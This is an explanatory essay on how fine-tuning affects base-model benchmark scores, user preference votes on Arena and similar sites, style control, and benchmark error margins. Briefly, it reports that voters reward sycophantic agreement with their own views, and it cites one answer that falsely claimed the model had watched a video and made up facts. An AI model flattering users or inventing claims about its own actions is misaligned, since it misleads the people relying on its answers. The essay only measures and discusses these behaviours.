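If this explanation is right, worked examples in the prompt should also make a base model better at chat. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a prompt of about 1,000 tokens containing three example conversations and a description of how an assistant should behave. They placed it before the user's question and didn't change the model's parameters. With a simple template and no examples, the base Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 out of 5 across six qualities, including helpfulness, clarity and safety. With URIAL it averaged 4.33, close to the official chat version's 4.47. The base Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, above its own chat version's 4.44. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers, and the researchers selected the prompts.

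The trick works less well on follow-up questions. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, had access to the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI doesn't offer to the public, and ran it and several other models on MT-bench:

| Model | First question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base, with URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 |
| GPT-4 | 8.96 | 9.03 |
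| Llama-3-70B base, with URIAL | 7.71 | 5.09 |
| Llama-3-70B chat version | 8.96 | 8.51 |

URIAL's examples each have only one question and one answer, which accounts for some of the gap. When Zhao and colleagues gave the base model Llama-3.1-8B examples with follow-up questions, its score on the second question rose from 5.31 to 6.44, though the chat version still scored 7.73. LIMA reports a similar effect from fine-tuning, where adding 30 multi-turn dialogues to the 1,000 training examples raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%. A standard MMLU run would not include conversations like these.

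Zhao and colleagues also found that base models are sensitive to how the software picks each token. When it always picked the most likely token, with a penalty for repetition, a newer version of the Mistral-7B base model scored about 6.5 on first questions without examples and 7.0 with URIAL. At more random settings, the base model without examples scored lower, while the chat version's score hardly changed. Researchers' choice of settings may therefore explain some of the low chat scores they report for base models.

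Worked examples should also shrink the MMLU gain from fine-tuning, because they help the base model most. Published figures for LLaMA-13B fit this. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) gave no worked examples in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, and the model's MMLU score rose by 7.0 points, from 42.3 to 49.3, after training on shared ChatGPT conversations. Zheng and colleagues gave five examples, and similar training raised the score by 5.1 points. The two teams prepared their data and tests separately, so I wouldn't put much weight on the two-point difference.

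### Users ask for things that the tests leave out

Wang and colleagues report that people who shared their ChatGPT conversations had asked for things such as programming help, résumé formatting tips, fan fiction and pronunciation advice. MMLU contains none of these tasks, and it has no questions where the best reply is to ask what the user means. Yet writing and brainstorming made up most of the customers' prompts in the InstructGPT study.

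The best evidence that this matters comes from Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned LLaMA-13B separately on each of 12 public training sets and on mixtures of them. They tested each version on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, then had GPT-4 compare its answers to 805 open-ended prompts with those of DaVinci003. Two of the training sets, SuperNI and FLAN v2, consist of existing academic language tasks rewritten as instructions.

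| Training set | MMLU (%) | BIG-Bench Hard (%) | Win rate against DaVinci003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.3 | 39.3 | – |
| SuperNI | 49.7 | 4.5 | 4.2% |
| FLAN v2 | 50.6 | 40.8 | 3.2% |
| OASST1, written by volunteers | 43.3 | 39.6 | 58.1% |
| Shared ChatGPT conversations | 49.3 | 40.4 | 70.5% |
| Mixture of seven sets | 49.3 | 43.3 | 56.5% |

The OASST1 row is the clearest case of a large change in preference with almost no change in scores. Training on OASST1 conversations raised MMLU by only 1.0 point and BIG-Bench Hard by 0.3, yet GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to DaVinci003's more often than not. The researchers didn't calculate a win rate for the base model, because it could hardly follow instructions without special prompting. Early studies had shown this contrast between preference and scores mainly on MMLU, and the OASST1 row shows it on BIG-Bench Hard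 too.

FLAN v2 has the opposite profile, as it did in the QLoRA experiments. Training on it produced the highest MMLU score of the 12 sets and the lowest win rate. Its answers are short, while those in the shared ChatGPT conversations are more than 11 times as long on average. A model trained to reply in a phrase will do well on a quiz but badly when someone wants a cover letter. The rank correlation between MMLU and win rate is −0.14 across all 12 sets, but 0.53 without the three made from academic tasks.

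Using GPT-4 as the judge probably exaggerates the contrast. Wang and colleagues found that its judgments closely followed the number of different tokens in a model's answers, which favours long, varied answers. OpenAI's human labelers showed a similar preference, though by a smaller margin, when they compared InstructGPT with a FLAN-trained GPT-3.

A narrow test can still predict what users will prefer if the models that do well on it also do well on everything else. This seems to happen when models differ in pretraining but share the same fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on their mixture of seven datasets. The two with MMLU scores below 35 had win rates of about 25%. LLaMA-7B scored 44.8 and won 48.6% of comparisons, and Llama-2-7B scored 49.2 and won 57.3%. MMLU was therefore a decent guide to which base model would make the better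 assistant, though a poor guide to which fine-tuning data to use.

### Scores can fall because of how a chat model answers

Fine-tuning can lower a score because of how the test is marked. Thakur and colleagues gave 400 TriviaQA questions to base and chat versions of the same models. They first scored the replies by *exact match*, which requires a reply to be identical to a reference answer, ignoring capitalization. They then had people grade the same replies.

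| Model | Exact match, base | Exact match, chat | Human grading, base | Human grading, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 56.00% | 0.25% | 72.75% | 56.50% |
| Llama-2-70B | 63.75% | 36.25% | 83.75% | 72.25% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.50% | 20.25% | 71.75% | 60.75% |

Exact match marked one of 400 answers from the chat version of Llama-2-13B as correct, while human graders accepted 226. The graders had instructions to accept a correct answer with unnecessary words, such as thanks for the question, which exact match rejects. But the prompt asked the chat models to answer in only a few words, so a user who wanted brevity would also have some reason to complain.

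But the format doesn't explain the whole loss. With human grading, the chat version of Llama-2-13B was still 16 points behind the base version, and the other chat models in the study were also less accurate than their base models. Thakur and colleagues examined the errors of the two Llama-2-70B versions and found that the chat version more often gave a plausible but wrong name. Asked for the first cricketer to score 10,000 Test runs, the base model correctly answered Sunil Gavaskar, while the chat model answered Sachin Tendulkar. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the model lose some knowledge.

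The chat model may still have the knowledge but have become worse at using it. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports this pattern in how models judge texts. Fine-tuning left the models' internal representation of the text intact, but in Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think it reduced the information available at the position where the model gives its answer. The change involved the early layers of the network and made the judgments worse, so it was more than a change in layout. It is not known whether the same thing happens when chat models fail to recall cricketers.

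Answer format can also sharply lower a BIG-Bench Hard score. When Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B on SuperNI, its MMLU score rose from 42.3 to 49.7, but its BIG-Bench Hard score fell from 39.3 to 4.5. Most likely, the model stopped producing answers that the scoring program could recognise. The test's prompts included worked examples that reason step by step before answering, while SuperNI trains models to give very short answers. A real loss of reasoning is unlikely to explain the drop, because random guessing on the two-answer tasks alone would give about 17% overall.

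### Flan-PaLM improved on both measures

Fine-tuning can improve both a model's test scores and how much people like its answers. In 2022, Google researchers led by Hyung Won Chung created Flan-PaLM by fine-tuning PaLM, a base model with 540 billion parameters, on a large collection of language tasks called Flan 2022. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by several of the same researchers, reports that this kind of training improved scores on traditional tests and also made answers to open-ended prompts more appealing to people. *UL2* (2022), another Google paper, lists Flan-PaLM's scores as 73.5% on MMLU and 57.9% on BIG-Bench Hard.

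Flan-PaLM's good result is consistent with the poor results of FLAN training elsewhere because the comparisons are different. Flan-PaLM beat an untuned base model, which is easy to do in a chat. The FLAN versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA lost to models trained on customers' requests or real conversations. Training on academic tasks can make a base model more useful and still leave it well behind a model trained on the kinds of requests users make.

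Flan-PaLM's training also resembled the tests more closely than conversations do. Its 1,836 tasks didn't include MMLU or BIG-Bench Hard, but they came in the same formats, some as bare instructions, some preceded by worked examples, and some with step-by-step reasoning. Longpre and colleagues measured how practice with these formats affected scores by leaving out one ingredient at a time while training a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. Without worked examples in the training data, its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell almost 14 points, from 52.4 to 38.7, when the test prompt had worked examples, but only 3 points, from 50.3 to 47.3, when it had none.

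The training used no human feedback either, and Longpre and colleagues contrast it with methods like InstructGPT's, which carried an alignment tax. A developer can also train on academic tasks and conversations together. Wang and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of seven datasets, which included FLAN v2, step-by-step reasoning examples and conversations. The model beat its base model by 7 points on MMLU and 4 on BIG-Bench Hard, and its answers won 56.5% of comparisons with DaVinci003's, though training on the ChatGPT conversations alone produced a higher win rate.

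### Training for reasoning adds more than format

The claim that fine-tuning adds little was most plausible when fine-tuning consisted of a few thousand conversations. Developers now spend much more on it, and much of the effort goes into improving reasoning, often by rewarding a model for solving mathematics or programming problems correctly.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for the best GSM8K score they could get from SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. They reached 58.4% starting from the base version, allowing programs of several gigabytes, and 82.8% starting from the fully fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning had only made existing ability easier to use, the two scores should have been closer. However, the fine-tuning data included the training problems from GSM8K and from the other main test in this comparison, so some of the gain may come from practice on very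 similar questions.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge differently, counting only what can be captured by changing the base model's last layer, which converts the model's internal state into scores for the next token. The paper reports that changing this layer was enough to make the model's answers safer and less toxic, but that the model still scored below the fully fine-tuned model on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to limit the definition to the last layer, and they found other short programs that did much better on GSM8K.

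These results weaken the hypothesis for reasoning more than for facts. Worked solutions can teach a model a method that applies to thousands of new problems, but learning who painted one picture doesn't help it identify who painted another. Fine-tuning for reasoning should therefore raise scores on mathematics tests and the reasoning parts of BIG-Bench Hard much more than scores on questions that only require recall. MMLU has both kinds of question, so its average can hide a large improvement in one of them.

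## What do users reward, and do they agree with one another?

Fine-tuning wins votes largely by changing how a model answers, but the votes alone don't show which of those changes users value. To infer this, researchers measure many properties of both answers in each comparison, such as length, layout and accuracy, and estimate how much each property raises the chance of winning when the others stay the same.

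### Accuracy counts most, mainly when an answer is badly wrong

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analyzed 128,317 English-language Arena votes on 105 models, from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. They recorded 13 features of each answer's style, including its length, headers, bold phrases and tone, and whether it had a table or emoji. They used a language model, GLM 5.2, to score every answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy alone. One answer that scored 0 contained a false claim that the model had watched a YouTube video, and a made-up time for when a player came up to bat. One that scored 5 had the correct dates for two years of China's college entrance exam, 7 and 8 June, but wrongly stated that the exam usually falls on the last weekend of the month.

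Economists call the value that someone places on an option its *utility*. Leaving out some smaller terms, Fradkin and colleagues treat the utility of an answer as a sum:

$$V = \delta + \sum_k \beta_k x_k - a\,L(s)$$

The $x_k$ are the style features, and each $\beta_k$ is the user's taste for one of them. $L(s)$ is the penalty for an accuracy score $s$ below 10, and $a$ is how much the user cares about accuracy. The constant $\delta$ is specific to the model that wrote the answer and captures whatever else makes people like that model. Tastes can differ between users and between prompts. When a user picks one of the two answers, the gap in utility predicts the choice as a gap in ratings does in the Bradley–Terry formula, but it is measured in logits. A tenth of a logit is about 17 points on Arena's rating scale. Users could also reject both answers, which the analysis treats as a third option,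 and they did so in 15% of votes.

For a user with average tastes and an average prompt, the estimates are:

| Difference between two otherwise identical answers | Utility gap (logits) | Win rate of the favoured answer | Users with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | 1.0 | 73% | – |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.39 | 60% | 9% |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | 0.29 | 57% | – |
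| Has a table | 0.16 | 54% | 42% |
| Has emoji | 0.10 | 52% | 46% |

Accuracy has the largest effect of anything they measured, but most of that effect comes from people avoiding answers that are mostly wrong. They care much less about the difference between a good answer and a perfect one. Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, one standard deviation in length is roughly a threefold difference, so an answer gains more from being three times as long than from correcting the errors that separate a 7 from a 10 in accuracy.

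How much users penalize errors also depends on the request. On some prompts, users tend to favor long answers full of lists, tables and bold text. When this tendency is one standard deviation stronger, the penalty for inaccuracy is 42% smaller.

The weight given to accuracy varies even more across users than across prompts. In the main estimate, 16% of users give accuracy no weight, while a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. The 16% figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers wrong answers. Without that assumption, an estimate in which 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the data equally well.

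The accuracy scores are imperfect. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, put 81% of answers in the same broad band (low, middle or high), but it moved more than half of the middle answers to the low or high band. Scoring mistakes like these make the link between accuracy and votes look weaker, so users may care about moderate errors somewhat more than the table suggests.

### What ten more benchmark points are worth

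Fradkin and colleagues also checked whether models with higher test scores have larger constants $\delta$. They used an index that averages seven tests, including a harder version of MMLU and tests of science, mathematics and programming. A score ten points higher on the index is associated with a constant 0.12 logits higher, which by itself would be enough for a model to win 53% of comparisons.

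The 0.12 leaves out the main ways a more capable model could please a user, so its small size doesn't show that users hardly notice test scores. The analysis accounts for accuracy and style separately, and the constant contains only what remains. Similarly, comparing the pay of people in the same job would miss much of the benefit of a degree, which is getting a better job.

When Fradkin and colleagues removed accuracy and style from the formula, so that the constants also captured their effects, a ten-point higher index score corresponded to an advantage of 0.25 logits, or a 56% win rate. Including accuracy and style therefore removes about half of this advantage. This fits the finding that models with higher index scores also give more accurate answers on average, with a correlation of 0.66.

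The larger figure isn't a causal effect either. Developers of high-scoring models may also train them more carefully for conversation, and the figure would include the effect of that training. Still, 0.25 is the better guide to how votes vary with test scores. The middle 80% of the models span 38 index points, and at that rate a model at the top of the range would beat one at the bottom about 72% of the time.

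A test score is less useful for predicting any single vote, because the accuracy of a model's answers varies so much. Differences between models account for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores. The other 91% is between answers from the same model, so the weaker model often gives the better answer.

### Do people overlook errors?

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They took about 5,200 pairs of answers from Arena votes cast in 2023 and had GPT-4-Turbo rate each answer on properties such as friendliness, clarity and relevance. They also had it list factual, mathematical and coding errors by severity, and they measured length in words. This gave 29 properties. For each property, they noted which answer had more of it, then estimated how often an answer would win if it were better on that property alone. They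 did the same for the preferences of 32 language models.

| Only difference between the answers | People choose the better one | GPT-4-Turbo chooses the better one |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer minor errors | 49% | 50% |
| Fewer moderate errors | 52% | 58% |
| Fewer severe errors | 63% | 76% |

Li and colleagues concluded that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced language models are. When a prompt expressed a personal view, people favoured support for that view more than any other property of an answer, which rewards sycophancy. People disliked answers that admit limits, for example by saying that the model can't help with something. This was among the three properties they liked least in all nine groups of prompts that the researchers highlight.

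The two studies agree more than their summaries suggest. Both find that small errors hardly affect votes and that serious ones do. In seven of the nine groups, having fewer severe errors was among people's three strongest preferences, and for knowledge questions it came first. People seem insensitive to errors mainly when compared with GPT-4-Turbo. That comparison favours GPT-4-Turbo because it also identified the errors, and a judge can be expected to mark down answers in which it has found mistakes. Four of the researchers checked a sample of its error reports and agreed with 85% of them, so some of the errors that people seemed to overlook may not have been errors.

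The studies also define accuracy differently. Fradkin and colleagues' judge gave very low scores to answers that failed to address a factual question, and on creative prompts it considered whether the answer followed the instructions. Li and colleagues treated relevance and following instructions as separate from accuracy, and found that people rewarded both.

Li and colleagues also dropped ties and votes for "both are bad". Someone who rejects two wrong answers shows that errors matter to them, but only Fradkin and colleagues count that vote.

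These findings don't explain away the preference for agreement, because Fradkin and colleagues didn't measure whether an answer supported the user's opinion. Users could value accuracy most among the listed properties and still vote for answers that flatter them.

### How style control works

Length affected votes in both studies, and in *RSI Arena* the longer answer won 72% of the time. Arena responded with style control, which LMSYS introduced in *Does style matter?* (2024). According to *RSI Arena*, style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

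Style control adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, for differences in the answers' length and in their numbers of list items, headers and bold phrases. Each difference is a proportion of the two answers' total, $(A - B)/(A + B)$. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, and for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520. The software then rescales each proportion so that the four are comparable. If $z$ stands for a rescaled difference, the logarithm of A's odds of winning is

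$$\frac{r_A - r_B}{174} + 0.249\,z_{\text{length}} + 0.031\,z_{\text{lists}} + 0.024\,z_{\text{headers}} + 0.019\,z_{\text{bold}}.$$

The 174 converts rating points to logits. The software estimates the four coefficients from the votes at the same time as the ratings.

Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same question, and A's answer is longer and more structured. The typical spreads below are made up for the example, but the coefficients are the ones LMSYS reported.

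| Feature | A | B | $(A-B)/(A+B)$ | Typical spread | $z$ | Coefficient × $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 600 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.498 |
| List items | 8 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.037 |
| Headers | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.024 |
| Bold phrases | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.559, nearly all of it from length. By the formula, if the two models have equal ratings, A should win 64% of votes on pairs like this. That win rate would put A almost 100 points ahead without style control, but with style control the models are rated equal. If A won only 60% of the votes, its style-controlled rating would be about 27 points below B's.

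Style control can change a model's rank by many places. In LMSYS's first results, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The shifts are larger on Compar:IA, a similar voting site run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) report in *What Wins a Vote?* that in July 2026, turning it on there moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

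Researchers have to choose which features to include in the formula. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues at Arena added emoji and tone in April 2025. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and adjusting for tone lowered the rank of expressive models such as Grok-3. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to make fun of them. A rude answer to such a request does what the user wanted, so it is odd to subtract its tone as if it were separate from its quality.

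### Is style a bias or part of a good answer?

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, runs a voting leaderboard and adjusts its scores for answer length, formatting and loading time. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) says these controls help to measure models' core capabilities. When one answer was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, the longer answer won 67% of the time. Users also tended to prefer answers that loaded more slowly, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought.

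A model's formatting can also depend more on how a site runs the model than on what the model can do. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini didn't consistently use headers and bold text when Scale AI ran them without special instructions. Adjusting for formatting alone raised o3 from 9th to 5th place. A developer who could get the same formatting by adding a line to the prompt would have good reason to ignore that difference in rank.

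On the other hand, an answer may be longer because it explains more. LMSYS acknowledged this problem from the start, noting, for example, that a worked explanation on a reasoning question adds both length and quality. If better models tend to write fuller and clearer answers, style control underrates them.

The French votes give some support to this side. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed about 137,000 votes that picked a winner, and people seemed to reward formatting that suited the task. An answer with more code blocks than the other (by one standard deviation) had 13% higher odds of winning on programming requests and 6% lower odds on writing requests. However, the researchers sorted the prompts by keywords, and a third fitted none of their categories.

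Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French ranking with seven capability tests or indexes and found that adjusting the ranking for formatting did not bring it closer to any of them. The correlation fell slightly for all seven, though every difference was within the margin of error. If style were mainly a bias that hides ability, removing it should have raised the correlations. The broadest of the seven, the Epoch Capabilities Index, covered 38 of their models. Its rank correlation with the French ranking was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and language.

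So the comparison gives no sign that style control makes a ranking a better measure of tested ability. It can't show that style is part of quality either, because a clear layout earns no credit on the tests. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that only an experiment that shows people the same content in different layouts can separate the two explanations. They recommend publishing both rankings.

Until someone runs that experiment on a large scale, the choice of ranking should depend on whether the reader can change a model's style. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes the adjusted ranking as an estimate of what people would prefer if every model wrote in the same style. That is useful to a developer who plans to set the style with instructions, but the unadjusted ranking is closer to the experience of someone who will use the model's default style.

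Fradkin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro instructions describing individual users' tastes, such as a liking for tables or short answers. Their formula predicts that each user would prefer the tailored answer to an ordinary one 68% of the time, while a user with average tastes would prefer it only 49% of the time. These are predictions for simulated users, and much of the gain comes from adding links, which the formula counts in an answer's favor whether or not they work. The results still suggest that a change in style that improves answers for one user often doesn't improve them for another.

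### Do individual users share the overall ranking?

Arena's ranking combines everyone's votes, so it might not match any particular person's preferences. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tested this in *Personalized Benchmarking*, using an early set of Arena votes on 20 models. For each of the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had taken part in at least 25 comparisons, they calculated a ranking from that user's votes and compared it with the ranking from everyone's votes.

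The average rank correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry ratings, about what random orderings would produce. It was 0.43 with Elo ratings, the chess method that Arena first used. Gârbacea and colleagues concluded that users' preferences diverge dramatically and that the overall ranking is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

A user's personal ranking can differ from the overall one simply because it rests on few votes. The average user in the study had 59 prompts. With 20 models and two in each comparison, that gives about six appearances per model, so a few lucky pairings could easily put a model near the top.

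A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that all users have identical tastes and that the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points. If the site pairs 20 fairly similar models at random, a rating based on $n$ votes has a typical error of about $1040/\sqrt{n}$ points. The expected correlation between one user's ratings and the true ones is then

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2 + \text{error}^2}}.$$

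| Votes by one user | Appearances per model | Typical error of a rating | Expected correlation if everyone agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (the minimum) | 2.5 | 208 points | 0.43 |
| 59 (the average) | 5.9 | 135 points | 0.59 |
| 380 (the maximum) | 38 | 53 points | 0.88 |

Even if users agreed completely, noise in their votes would keep the correlations far below 1. Most of the 115 users probably cast fewer than the average of 59 votes, because a few very active users raise that average, so complete agreement would give a typical correlation of around 0.5. The Elo result of 0.43 is not far below that. If the models' true ratings were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 150 points, complete agreement would give about 0.7, leaving more room for real differences in taste. Either way, noise accounts for a large part of the gap between 0.43 and 1.

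The Bradley–Terry result of 0.04 is harder to explain. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that this method picks up individual preferences better, while Elo smooths them towards the overall ranking. But they calculated each user's Elo ratings from that user's votes alone, starting every model at the same score, so smoothing would pull the models' ratings towards one another, not towards other people's preferences. Both methods used the same votes, so if those votes had nothing in common with the overall ranking, the Elo correlation should also have been close to zero.

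Bradley–Terry handles small samples poorly. If a model has won or lost all of its two or three comparisons, the formula has no finite rating for it, and its rank depends on when the software stops searching. This should make the order arbitrary among the winners and among the losers, but winners should still rank above losers. The 0.04 therefore seems lower than even this noise would produce, and it may come from some detail of the calculation, so it's weak evidence that users disagree.

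More votes per person would settle the question, but few people have cast many. *PerSPL* (2026), which tries to predict individual users' choices, starts from active users in the same data. After removing ties and setting aside a fifth of each user's votes for testing, it finds only 38 people with 25 votes left.

Fradkin and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating how tastes vary across the population instead of ranking models for each person. In their simulations with ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest average utility, yet 53% of users would be better off with one of the other nine. But giving every user their own best model wins only 55% of comparisons against giving everyone Gemini.

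The gain is larger when a system has all ten answers to a prompt and picks the one that suits the user. Such a system wins 65% of the time, against 54% for one given only the prompt. The models it picks have an average test index of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini, so the index doesn't measure everything users want from a model. But this analysis can't separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's preferences between votes. If tastes are less stable than the analysis assumes, the benefit of knowing the user will be smaller.

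### Age makes more difference than politics or ethnicity

Comparing groups of people gives many more votes to work with. Arena's voters are anonymous and choose to take part, so for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), at the research company Prolific, recruited and paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. They sampled people by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and weighted the results to match census data. The study is called HUMAINE, and a conference version called DIVERSE reports slightly smaller numbers.

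Participants chose a topic and exchanged at least three messages with two unnamed models at once. They then said which model was better overall and on four specific qualities. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of the 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the true favourite.

A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. The statistical method pulls each group's results towards the average unless the votes clearly differ, so these shifts are less likely to be noise than the rankings of individual users.

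A shift of 2.8 places still means broad agreement. If the age groups' rankings were unrelated to the overall one, the average difference among 28 models would be about nine places. Many of the lower-ranked models were also so close that a small change in votes could move them several places.

The age differences matter most for sites whose voters are mostly young. On Scale AI's leaderboard, the median user is 31, only 7% of users are 55 or older, and 89% have a college degree. A company choosing an assistant for pensioners can't assume that pensioners would rank the models in the same order as these users.

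Answers to the specific questions also show that an overall vote may be a poor measure of ability. Among participants aged 18 to 34, 32% of comparisons were ties on how well the models did the task, but only about 10% were ties overall. These participants therefore named an overall winner in at least 22% of comparisons despite seeing no difference in task performance. Across all ages, 65% of comparisons were ties on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely give people a chance to judge those qualities.

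### A vote doesn't record how much someone cares

Even in a perfectly representative sample, the model that wins the most votes can have the lower average utility. Suppose that 60% of users prefer model A by 2 logits, and the other 40% prefer model B by 4 logits. The first group votes for A 88% of the time and the second group does so 2% of the time, so A wins 54% of votes overall. But B has the higher average utility, by 0.4 logits, because its supporters have a stronger preference.

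The same 54% would appear if everyone slightly preferred A. If each person votes only once, even millions of votes aren't enough to tell the two situations apart. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a general result that each model's average utility cannot be recovered from one comparison per user. Repeated votes by the same people would help, because someone who chooses B every time probably has a stronger preference than someone who chooses it slightly more often than not. In Arena's data up to January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average.

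## How much does a small difference in score or win rate mean?

A one-point difference in accuracy doesn't mean the same thing as a one-point difference in win rate. Suppose model A gets 88% of a test's questions right and model B gets 86%. If each question were a match, A might win the 6% that only it gets right, lose the 4% that only B gets right, and tie the other 90%, where both are right or both are wrong. A's win rate would then be 51% if a tie counts as half a win, as LMSYS counted it, or 60% if ties are ignored.

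When ties count as half, a lead of $g$ accuracy points always gives a win rate of $50 + g/2$ percent, so a 60% win rate requires a 20-point lead in accuracy. Votes on chat answers can produce a large gap in win rate much more easily, because people can prefer one of two correct answers. Voters picked a winner in 64% of the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied.

### The margin of error on a test score

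A test's questions are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, and another equally good set would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the textbook measure of this uncertainty, the standard error, to language models. For a model that gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 88% accuracy on MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.88 \times 0.12 / 14{,}000} \approx 0.0027$, or 0.27 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, so the score is 88%, give or take about half a point.

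The gap between two models' scores is less certain than either score alone, because both can be off. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score, or 0.39 points, and the 95% margin is about 0.8 points. Luck could easily produce a lead of half a point, but almost certainly not one of two points.

In practice the errors aren't independent, since a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for others. Comparing the models question by question takes advantage of this, because the questions on which they agree cancel out. If A alone is right on a share $a$ of the questions and B alone on a share $b$, then

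$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\frac{a + b - (a-b)^2}{n}}.$$

With the 6% and 4% from the example above, the standard error is 0.27 points and the margin of error is about 0.5 points. If the two models' errors were independent, they would disagree on 23% of the questions instead of 10%.

Readers of a leaderboard rarely have the question-by-question results, but they can often roughly estimate the margin of error for the gap between two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on most tests, the standard error of the gap, calculated question by question, is about the same as the standard error of one model's score.

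Small tests are much less precise. GPQA Diamond, a popular set of graduate-level science questions, has only 198. At 88% accuracy on a test of that size, the margin for the gap is 6.4 points with independent errors, and about 4.5 points by Wang's rule. A test that should reveal a real difference most of the time needs an even larger gap to work with. In Miller's example of a 198-question test with questions of every difficulty, two models must be 13.2 points apart for the test to detect the difference 80% of the time. Having each model answer every question ten times reduces this to 7.5 points. (One variance in the example should be 1/12 instead of 1/9, which lowers the two figures to about 12.9 and 6.8.)

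Averaging over repeated answers helps because a model that writes out its reply may be right on one try and wrong on the next. Wang shows the combined effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. For typical models at 50% accuracy, comparing only the two overall scores requires a gap of 11 points for statistical significance. Comparing task by task reduces that to 8 points, and averaging over many tries as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

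A score is less precise when the test's questions are related. DROP, one of the reading tests on which InstructGPT lost points, has about 16 questions per passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points for an Anthropic model's DROP score when treating the questions as unrelated, and 1.34 points after grouping them by passage.

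All these margins account only for chance, not for the effect of how researchers run the test, which can be far larger. For example, the Gemma model scored 20 points higher on MMLU when researchers graded its written answers instead of its first-token probabilities.

### How a slightly better model can win most votes

A win rate depends on how consistently one model's answers are better, and says little about how much better they are. The following numbers are made up to illustrate this. Suppose every answer has a quality that voters can see, and the voter always picks the better answer. Each model's answers vary around its own average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, and A's average is 0.2 higher than B's. The difference between one answer from each then has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{2} \approx 0.28$, so

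$$P(\text{A wins}) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.2}{0.28}\right) \approx 76\%,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Only the ratio of the two numbers matters:

| A's average lead | Standard deviation of each model's answers | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 76% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 59% |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 76% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 92% |

A's lead in the last row is a tenth of its lead in the first, but A wins far more often because its answers are almost always slightly better.

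Suppose a right-or-wrong test gives a point to any answer with a quality above 0.4, and model A's answers average 1.2 while model B's average 1.0. A passes more than 99.99% of the time and B 99.87%. On a 198-question test, both would most likely get a perfect score, so the test would show no difference between them. If the pass mark were 1.0 instead, A would score 84% and B 50%. A right-or-wrong test can therefore be very sensitive to a difference in quality when the pass mark is close to the models' usual level, but miss the same difference when both models pass easily.

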